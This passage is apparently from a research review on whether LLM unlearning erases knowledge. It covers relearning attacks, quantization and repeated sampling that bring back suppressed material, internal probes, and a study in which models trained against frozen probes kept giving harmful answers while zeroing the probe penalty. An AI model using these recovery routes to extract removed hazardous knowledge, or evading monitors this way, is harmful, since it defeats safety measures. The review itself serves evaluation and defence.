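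Something like method B happens in practice. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained a Zephyr model that gradient ascent had badly damaged, and its accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 16.5 points. Its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, so they concluded that the training had partly repaired the model but not restored the targeted knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with unequal starting points by saving each model repeatedly during unlearning and comparing versions with almost the same accuracy on the forget set.

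### Facts the training never mentions

Deeb and Roger created the held-out-facts design to test whether information is gone from a model's weights. They count it as gone if the weights would be the same had the facts been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would be slightly different. After perfect unlearning, the weights should not depend on the founding year.

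Deeb and Roger worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth covered the birthdays of invented people, which they first taught the model. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, then retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Their main results cover only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material.

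recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Accuracy often came back even when Deeb and Roger dropped the retain term and let unlearning damage the model, so the need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain why the facts survived.

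The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it does not measure excess recovery. There is no retain-only model for these facts, but Deeb and Roger ran the equivalent control for the birthdays. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose the original model scored 80% on some set of facts after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at about 70%. If a model without the knowledge scored 31%, then 49 of the original model's 80 points would depend on knowledge, and the unlearned model would have recovered 39 of those 49, or 80%. This correction is modest, so the conclusion probably holds, although historical events are less independent of one another than random birthdays.

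The same correction makes a much bigger difference to the birthdays themselves, where the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%. These two methods may therefore have erased nearly everything. RMU did not, as its high recovery rate shows. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short round of fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model new facts and then remove them, make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

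They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is definitely still there. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, so that only the first half could store them. Then they fixed the first half and unlearned using only the second. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. This is close to a nerve block, since the source was intact and only the later part of the pathway had changed. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of the forgotten ones back to 83%.

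A low score in this test is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high score is that it was retained. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also doesn't suit capabilities such as writing code, because retraining on any coding task gives the model practice for other coding tasks.

### What kind of text brings the answers back

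Hu and colleagues found that retraining can bring back a missing answer even when the retraining text doesn't mention it. On TOFU, they chose one book by each forgotten author, removed every question that mentioned it, and retrained the unlearned model on a sample of the remaining questions. Before unlearning, the model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning, it gave the title as "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions about another of his books, it gave *Le Petit Sultan* again.

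When unlearning had been brief, retraining recovered more than 70% of the missing keywords. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover, and longer retraining didn't always help. Hu and colleagues checked that the keywords could not be inferred from the retraining text alone, which partly substitutes for comparison with a retain-only model. This is convincing for an invented book title. They also recovered the name Hermione Granger by retraining on passages about other characters, but that is weaker evidence, because Llama 2 had presumably been trained on many web pages that mention her before it was fine-tuned on the books.

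In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists contained seven repetitions of the pair, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in 8% of tests after 7 training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With a single repetition, it never did. This suggests that unlearning had made both names less likely but left the association between them in place, so restoring the first name also restored the second.

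Researchers disagree about how much the training text's relevance to the forgotten material matters. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades training texts by relevance, found that more relevant texts bring back more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. The more relevant texts in *BLUR* were also longer, so one pass through them took more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and compared the best results reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. Filler can't teach a model anything about Harry Potter, so new learning doesn't explain that result, though repaired fluency might explain some of it.

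Yoon and colleagues think the form of the sentences matters more. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from a model, trained it further on one of two texts, and tested whether it could give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. The first text contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained questions in the same format as the test, but only about authors the model was meant to remember. The second text brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first text restored no names, while the second restored names within a few updates.

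This is surprising because the first text contained the forgotten names and the second did not. A retain-only model is hardly needed here, since nobody could work out "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from questions about other people. Yoon and colleagues propose an explanation similar to that for the "Anthony Mark" experiment. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that opens each answer, "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the name itself less. Training on the same phrase with other names brought back the opening, and the forgotten name followed. When they paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the phrase and the name became about equally unlikely. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining no longer brought the names back.

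A relearning test can therefore miss retained knowledge if the tester retrains the model on the wrong text. Someone who had retrained the gradient ascent model only on questions about the same authors would have concluded that the names were gone.

### Models that resist relearning

Later studies mostly agree that standard methods are easy to reverse. Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained several unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles, and all the models unlearned with standard methods regained the ability to answer questions about the articles. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained TOFU models on the forget set itself. This design has no held-out facts, so its only comparison is with a retrained model. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers quickly regained the material. The paper's new method slowed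 this recovery but still fell short of the retrained model.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports much stronger resistance to relearning. In one test of its new method, the forget set covered five topics. Retraining used two of them, and 60 questions tested the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In another test, the model had forgotten all 20 answers on a single topic, and after 1,000 steps of retraining on 10 of them, it could answer only one of the other 10. But with a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, accuracy rose to 58% after training on unrelated, well-known facts. The samples are small, and without a model that had never learned the facts for comparison, we can't tell whether 9 out of 60 is better than guessing. Still, the new method's models recovered far less than those in Deeb and Roger's tests, where recovery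 was nearly complete.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* uses both controls. It retrains unlearned TOFU models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, tests them on other forgotten authors, and gives the retain-only model the same training. An answer counts as revived if its overlap with the true answer rises from less than half of the original model's overlap before retraining to at least half afterwards. The study subtracts the retain-only model's revival rate from the unlearned model's and calls the difference excess revival.

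Revival rates varied widely within a single method. After gradient difference, 80% of answers revived with some settings and 2.5% with others. After RMU, the rates ranged from 69.5% to zero. Only 2% revived after DPO training to say "I don't know", although Yoon and colleagues found such refusal-based training especially easy to reverse with text in the same format. Developers therefore have to test the particular model, because knowing which method was used reveals little about whether its effects will last. The low rates come from TOFU, whose facts may be unusually easy to erase.

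There is too little evidence to say whether larger models retain forgotten material more firmly. Ataee and Triantafillou ran relearning tests on four models. In the three with 3 to 8 billion parameters, retraining restored the most forgotten material after the methods that had looked best beforehand. Several methods had barely changed the fourth, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so there was little to recover. Adaptive RMU had lowered its score somewhat, and retraining restored 6 points.

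### Rounding the weights

Some forgotten material comes back without any training. Developers routinely quantize models, which means storing their weights with fewer digits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can undo unlearning.

The simplest form rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size:

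rounded weight = step × round(weight / step)

step = largest weight / 2^(*N*−1)

*N* is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 with 4 bits, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, and the change remains. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities usually make small changes to the weights. After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the rounded original.

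Some methods included a retain term, which was either training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model. Across these methods, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. These percentages seem to compare each model with the original at the same precision, without subtracting what a retain-only model would score. Zhang and colleagues also ran a retain-only model, and the table below uses its scores to calculate the excess for reproducing the wording of the Harry Potter books.

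| Model | Full precision | 4-bit | Change | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | −14.5 | – |
| Retain-only | 14.3 | 13.6 | −0.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 | +17.9 | 18.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | +62.6 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 | +65.6 | 66.3 |
| NPO with retain penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | +58.5 | 59.2 |

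Three of the four models recovered most of the wording. The fourth, gradient ascent with retain training, ended only 4.3 points above the retain-only model, which recovered none. Most of the fourth model's excess recovery comes from starting at zero, as with method B in the invented example.

The excess is smaller for questions about the news articles. NPO with retain training rose from 46.1 to 51.4, but the retain-only model also rose, from 33.1 to 36.0, which leaves an excess of 2.4 points. The NPO model had not forgotten much before rounding, when it already scored 13 points above the retain-only model.

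Rounding is more like an anaesthetic wearing off than retraining is, because it removes the effect of the intervention without adding information about the forgotten material. Whatever returns must therefore have been in the unlearned model's weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that makes larger changes to the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set. When they applied it to gradient ascent with the retain penalty, the score for the books' wording stayed at about 16 after rounding. The remedy was hard to tune, and with one of the other methods it destroyed the model's performance on a test of factual knowledge. Larger changes to the weights will survive rounding whether or not they erase anything, so a low score after rounding is weak evidence of erasure.

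### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that never appears under greedy decoding may appear occasionally in use. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by sampling *k* answers to each question and keeping the one that reveals the most:

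leak@*k* = expected value of the highest score among *k* answers

If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a leak@1 of 0.01 and a leak@128 of 0.72. To estimate the measure, the researchers generated 200 answers per question. If *c* of them reveal the fact, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that include at least one of those *c*:

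estimated leak@*k* = 1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) / C(200, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, leakage scores rose steeply for every standard method, but they also rose steeply for a retain-only model.

| Model | Leak@1 | Above retain-only | Leak@128 | Above retain-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.119 | 0.886 | 0.264 |
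| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.092 | 0.835 | 0.213 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.745 | 0.123 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | – | 0.622 | – |

A model that has never read about an author will eventually name the right genre or country if it gets 128 attempts, so most of NPO's 0.745 comes from guessing. Still, NPO's score moves closer to the original model's with more attempts. It is about 31% of the way from the retain-only model's score to the original's with one answer, and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling therefore reveals some knowledge that doesn't appear in a single answer, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

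Lucky guesses can be very specific. On a question about the news articles, which asked what number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland, the retain-only model gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts. An author's full name is harder to guess. When asked for the author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, the NPO model gave the right name, Moshe Ben-David, at least once in 128 attempts, while the retain-only model's most revealing answer was "Amos Golan".

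Guessing is an even bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. Picking at random among four options gives a 90% chance of hitting the right one within eight attempts. The researchers found that RMU's score on WMDP rose with repeated sampling, and they confirmed the trend with open-ended questions, but they had no retain-only model to show how much of the rise came from guessing. NPO's score stayed flat at 26%, but only because the method had damaged the model too much. When they added an "I don't know" option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its open-ended answers were gibberish.

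Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method that samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Combined with gradient difference, it lowered leak@128 to 0.041. This is far below the retain-only model's 0.622, though they present it as a success. A model that had never seen the material would guess right much more often, so this one has probably learned to avoid the right answers. The result isn't evidence of erasure, though it might suit a developer who wants strong suppression.

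### Slightly altered inputs

Hsu and colleagues measured residual knowledge in image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "cat" or "truck". They altered pictures from the forget set too slightly for a person to notice, and counted a picture as residual knowledge if the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that the retrained model got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this was true of more than 7% of the forget set.

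The two models may agree on the original pictures and still differ in this way. Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee that their results are statistically close to retraining, but Hsu and colleagues proved that even this doesn't rule out disagreement on altered inputs. Their proof treats a picture with thousands of pixels as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In such a space, if two models disagree over a large enough region, almost every point lies close to that region, so a small alteration is enough to reach a point where they disagree. The proof assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. This is less extreme than it sounds, because most possible inputs are random noise and not recognisable pictures.

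Disagreement alone does not show residual knowledge, because the retrained model might be the one that recognises the altered picture. Two models retrained from different random starting points would also disagree on some altered pictures, even though neither had seen the originals. Their rate of disagreement would be a useful baseline for the 7%.

These results don't transfer directly to language models, where the nearest equivalent of an altered picture is a reworded question. Several research groups have found that unlearned language models sometimes answer a reworded question correctly after failing the original. As with the pictures, this counts as residual knowledge only if a retain-only model fails the reworded question.

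## Whether internal readings predict recovery, and what training against them does

Relearning tests are slow, and their results depend on the text the tester chooses. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its shortest relearning test took about 30 minutes on a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 25 seconds for a score based on the weights. A quick internal measurement that predicted recovery would save a lot of computation. A developer might also want to train a model to score better on it, but this could change the score without removing the knowledge.

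### Turning hidden states into a score

*Measure, Don't Optimize* tests both uses with J-Access, which measures how close a forgotten concept comes to appearing in a model's answers. The researchers start with prompts that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. For example, a prompt might mention the birthplace and date of birth of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They keep only the prompts on which the unlearned model is silent, meaning its answer contains no part of the name.

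They then translate hidden states from the middle and later layers into words. The logit lens skips the layers between a hidden state and the output, whereas the Jacobian lens approximates them with a single table of numbers:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(later layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

word scores = *W* × normalise(*J h*)

Each entry in *J* is how much, on average, one number in the later hidden state changes when one number in the current hidden state rises slightly. The average covers many ordinary texts and includes each token's effect on itself and on the tokens after it. *W* is the output layer's table, and "normalise" is the rescaling the model applies just before that layer. The result is approximate because the real layers respond differently to different texts.

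Next, the researchers check whether any piece of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. The access rate *A* is the share of silent prompts on which this happens. Even a retain-only model has a rate above zero, presumably because parts of common names sometimes reach the top ten by chance. J-Access therefore rescales the rate:

J-Access = (*A*(unlearned) − *A*(retain-only)) / (*A*(original) − *A*(retain-only))

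All three rates cover only the prompts on which the unlearned model is silent. A J-Access score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in the retain-only model, and 1 means it is as accessible as in the original. Suppose the name reaches the top ten on 10% of these prompts in the retain-only model, 90% in the original and 66% in the unlearned model. J-Access is then (66 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.70.

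### An audit of 398 models

The researchers applied J-Access to 398 public models covering eight unlearning methods on TOFU's 10% task. The access rate was above the retain-only level in 85% of them, and significantly above it in 73% after correcting for the number of tests. The 73% figure is more informative, because chance alone could put up to about half of perfectly unlearned models above the retain-only level. The median J-Access was 0.69, so the typical model had covered only 31% of the distance from the original to the retain-only model.

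Four of the methods in the table below train a model to give a different answer. IdkNLL is ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, and IdkDPO uses the same answers as the preferred option in DPO. AltPO uses plausible false answers. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own output after lowering the scores of the forgotten answers.

| Method | Above retain-only | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
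|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The result for IdkNLL agrees with the Unlearning Depth Score, which is measured by moving hidden states into the original model. By that score, most facts were also intact after this kind of training. Across the audited models, J-Access and the depth score had a correlation of −0.72, which is negative because a high depth score means more erasure. J-Access showed no signal for similar authors that the models had never seen, and refitting the lens after unlearning made little difference, so it seems to detect something specific to the forgotten authors.

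NPO ranks far ahead of SimNPO on J-Access, but Lee and colleagues gave SimNPO the better depth score. This may be partly because their comparison used each method's best settings, whereas the J-Access medians include all settings. Some of the NPO models may also be so damaged that the lens can't read anything from them, which would lower J-Access whether or not the knowledge was gone.

### Whole models and single facts

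To test whether J-Access predicts recovery, the researchers computed Spearman correlations between J-Access and the excess revival of selected models in the relearning test. These correlations compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1.

Models with higher J-Access tended to recover more (correlation 0.35), and adjusting for forget quality and general ability barely changed this (0.33). The correlation averaged 0.45 within single methods, so the result doesn't only reflect differences between methods. It rose to 0.71 when the researchers looked for important words from the answers as well as names. But it was only 0.18 among models that passed a lenient test of forgetting (forget quality above 0.01). These models matter most in practice, because a developer would reject the others without looking inside them.

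J-Access predicted the speed of recovery better. Its score had a correlation of −0.70 with the number of training steps needed for the average probability of the held-out answers to reach half its level in the original model. Some of this correlation may come from answers that were already fairly probable before retraining, because a model that starts closer to that level has less to recover.

J-Access was almost useless for predicting whether a single fact would revive. The researchers calculated how often a fact that later revived had a higher score than one that stayed lost, where 0.5 is chance. With the direction of the prediction fixed in advance, the result for J-Access was 0.504. The probability of the right answer before retraining was a slightly better predictor, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to the other predictors improved the result by only 0.0002.

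The researchers suggest that unlearning disables a pathway that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts reopens it for the rest. This fits the experiment in which training with a stock phrase brought back authors' names that the training text did not contain. A nerve block similarly numbs every part of the foot that the nerve serves, and feeling returns to all of them as the drug clears. But noise could be a simpler explanation for the gap between models and facts. A reading for one fact may be very noisy, and averaging over hundreds of prompts would remove much of the noise even if each fact had its own pathway.

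### Other predictors of recovery

Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning had changed a model's sensitivity to its weights on the forget texts, then retrained 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Perhaps surprisingly, the versions with larger changes recovered more, with a correlation of 0.65. After RMU, for example, retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten material by 27 points. A likely reason for the correlation is that methods that had barely changed the model left little to recover. Models that unlearning had broken also recovered little, so a developer who looked only at recovery could mistake a broken model for a robust one. Without the broken models, the correlation was about the same, at 0.68, but with only eight models left it was no longer statistically significant.

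Chen and colleagues tried to predict recovery from which weights unlearning had changed. In fine-tuning, the size of the update to a weight depends partly on the size of the input to that weight. If a weight receives large inputs on forget text and almost none on retain text, later training on retain text will hardly move it, so a change made there should last. For each weight *w*, they calculated two measures of importance:

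*F* = |*w*| × input size on forget text / input size on retain text

*R* = |*w*| × input size on retain text / input size on forget text

Their predictor, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), compares these with *D*, the squared change in each weight:

FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers have their large values in the same places. A high FRAG therefore means unlearning mostly changed weights important for the forget set. On 30 TOFU models, FRAG had a correlation of −0.78 with recovery after retraining on a mixture of forget and retain text. The total distance the weights moved was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.36.

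Much of FRAG's success seems to come from separating methods that set selected weights to zero from methods that adjust weights throughout the network. It is less useful for comparing methods of the second kind with each other. In the published averages for both model sizes, NPO had a lower FRAG than gradient difference or RMU but also recovered the least, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks these methods only coarsely.

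Whether a reading is reassuring may also depend on how someone tries to recover the knowledge. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared a model's hidden states for questions that named a concept with those for the same questions without the name. If the model knows the concept, adding the name should shift the hidden states in a consistent direction. Across about 45 unlearned models, more scatter in these shifts correlated with less recovery when the researchers put examples in the prompt (−0.51). When they altered the hidden states directly, more scatter on a related measure correlated with more recovery (0.48).

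The different measures make this reversal harder to interpret. Recovery from examples in the prompt was also close to zero for all the methods, so the first correlation is based on very small differences between them. Peleg and colleagues didn't test relearning, but their results are a reason not to assume that a reading that predicts one kind of recovery will predict another.

### Training a model to lower its score

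If high J-Access goes with more recovery, a developer might add a penalty for it during unlearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* tested this with two penalty strengths and with no penalty, training three models per setting. The table compares these models with others that were trained without the penalty and differed in how deeply unlearning had affected them. Utility is TOFU's score for general ability.

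| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Utility | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 2.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more answers returned after retraining. In the models without a penalty, low J-Access was associated with deep erasure and little recovery. This relationship no longer held when models were trained directly for a lower score, apparently because the network could change how it represented the names without losing them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

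The experiment doesn't show what would happen at a much lower score. Even the stronger penalty lowered J-Access only to 0.55, far above the deep gradient difference model's 0.09. It also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. The penalty may have interfered with the rest of the unlearning, which could explain the extra recovery even if the names were not concealed.

The depth score didn't reflect the extra recovery either, staying between 0.75 and 0.78 while the share of revived answers rose by ten percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest that a high depth score before relearning could let developers skip some of the later tests. The score did separate the shallow models from the deep ones, but here developers relying on it would have missed a sizeable difference in recovery between models with nearly the same score.

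### Training against probes that adapt

A different method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), appears to have reduced recovery. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed it after their text-generating probes had recovered forgotten material from hidden states. PARS trains such probes on several layers to reproduce the forget text, while training the model to make the probes fail:

*L*(PARS) = *L*(forget) + α × *L*(retain) − β × mean over layers of *L*(best probe)

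*L*(forget) is the NPO loss, and *L*(retain) is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. *L*(best probe) is the loss of a probe after it has been trained to read the current model as well as possible. This term is subtracted, so the total falls when the best probe does badly. α and β weight the last two terms. Training the probes adds about two hours to a run and needs 15% more graphics memory for the news benchmark and 50% more for TOFU.

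On the news version of MUSE, Reisizadeh and colleagues compared PARS with several other methods before and after their 75-step relearning test. One of these, SAM, adds sharpness-aware minimisation to NPO to find weights where small changes are less likely to undo the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE to keep forgotten material from returning when developers quantize a model.

| Method | Wording before | Wording after | Questions before | Questions after |
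|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS ended with the lowest scores for reproducing the articles' wording and for answering questions about them, 35% and 10% below SAM's. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which don't match its results table. The PARS and SAM models had similar general abilities, so a collapse in ability doesn't explain the difference.

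The comparison has no retain-only model, so it can't separate recovered knowledge from new learning. After relearning, the models unlearned with gradient difference and SimNPO scored well above the original model's 56.3 for wording. They must have learned some of the text afresh, since they could hardly have recovered more than the original model knew. Some of the apparent recovery in the other rows is probably new learning too.

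In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, a model retrained without the articles scored about 20 for wording before any relearning. PARS started far lower, at 0.9, and reached 26.8 after 75 steps of relearning. The retrained model might well reach 26.8 after the same 75 steps, in which case PARS would show no excess recovery. PARS may have erased the articles, or made the model slower to relearn them.

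On TOFU, PARS leaked fewer answers than NPO before relearning (13.0% compared with 18.6%), but both leaked 20.4% afterwards. PARS also made the forget text extremely improbable. One test averages the least probable 40% of tokens and expresses the result in standard deviations from the model's expected value. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as a success, because a lower score means less memorisation. But as with MUSE's privacy leakage score, such an extreme value could reveal which text the developer had tried to remove.

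### Why the two results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The J-Access experiments all used TOFU, where PARS didn't reduce recovery compared with NPO either. PARS helped after relearning only on the news articles, whose exact wording may be easier to suppress than short facts. PARS also penalises every token of the forget text that its probes can predict, whereas J-Access checks mainly for names.

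The readings also differ in whether they adapt during training. The J-Access penalty apparently used a fixed lens, so training could lower the penalty by moving the names to directions the lens didn't cover. A PARS probe can adapt when the information moves. Refitting the lens would help only partly, because the lens is fitted to ordinary text. It would adjust to general changes in the network, but it wouldn't be trained to find the forgotten facts, as a probe is.

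*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how much this can matter, though for harmful and dishonest answers rather than unlearning. The researchers trained models against probes that detected these traits in the hidden states. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate model, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

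After this training, new linear probes could still detect both traits almost as well as in the original models. Training with adaptive probes had changed the models' behaviour without removing the information that the probes used. This is useful for continuing to monitor a model for dishonesty, but in unlearning, a fact that remained readable would count against erasure. The comparison is limited because recognising a harmful text isn't the same as storing a forgotten fact.

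The choice of layers may also matter. PARS trained probes on four layers in the second half of a 16-layer model for TOFU, and on four of the last eight layers of a 32-layer model for the news articles. Information in earlier layers could survive, and later training might reconnect it to the output. The failure of the same kind of probes at the layers PARS targeted is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network.

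Differences in relearning could explain much of the rest. The J-Access study tested the model on authors left out of the retraining text, while Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained on part of the forget set they tested. Chen and colleagues show how sensitive results are to such choices. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly when given the beginning. In one TOFU model unlearned with RMU, extraction strength was 0.035 before relearning, 0.038 after training on the forget set alone, and 0.461 after training on forget and retain text together. With half the learning rate, training on the same mixture raised it only to 0.047.

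The length of training also matters. After ten passes through the mixture, extraction strength reached 0.999 with RMU and 0.820 with NPO, but also 0.365 in the retain-only model. Chen and colleagues' own method, which sets weights important for the forget set to zero, did somewhat better at 0.752. After one pass it had reached only 0.120, much closer to the retain-only model's 0.068, though the method considerably reduced general ability. A single relearning test could therefore make the same method look robust or easy to reverse.

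To separate these explanations, researchers could unlearn four copies of one TOFU model with the same NPO settings, varying only the extra penalty. One copy would have no extra penalty, one would have a penalty on J-Access with a fixed lens, one would have the same penalty with a lens refitted after every update, and one would have a penalty based on the PARS probes. All the penalties would cover the same layers. They would then retrain every copy and a retain-only model on some of the forgotten authors, using several learning rates and mixtures of text, and test them on the other forgotten authors. They would have to compare copies with similar general ability.

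If recovery rose when the penalty used the fixed lens but fell when it used the refitted one, the problem would be keeping the lens fixed. If only the PARS probes reduced recovery, an effective penalty would probably need a probe that searches for the forgotten material. If none of the penalties helped on TOFU, but PARS came closer than NPO to a retain-only model on the news articles, the type of material would most likely explain the difference.

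## Removing the knowledge itself instead of its expression

Most unlearning methods start from a network that has already learned the material, and they leave much of it in place. Even PARS works on weights that once produced the answers. Similarly, an injection at the dorsal root ganglion acts nearer the source of phantom pain than an ordinary nerve block, but the source is still there when the drug wears off. To avoid leaving knowledge in the network, researchers have tried keeping the material out of the training data, copying a model's behaviour into a new network, and confining the material to a part of the network that they can delete.

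### Filtering the training data

A perfect filter would produce a retain-only model, which would have nothing to erase. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models for the biology part of WMDP by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Unlearning researchers had previously lacked a retain-only model for comparison on that part of the benchmark.

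Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology papers, and software used these terms to flag training documents. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and remove those it judged hazardous, which took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which cut 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

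The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Hazardous knowledge was harder to measure because always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

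The filtered models also regained the knowledge slowly, over as many as 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on related papers. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the original training, had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that trains a finished model to change its hidden states on harmful text.

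This is still a low barrier in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the retraining would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, because WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce, though that figure includes writing the exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

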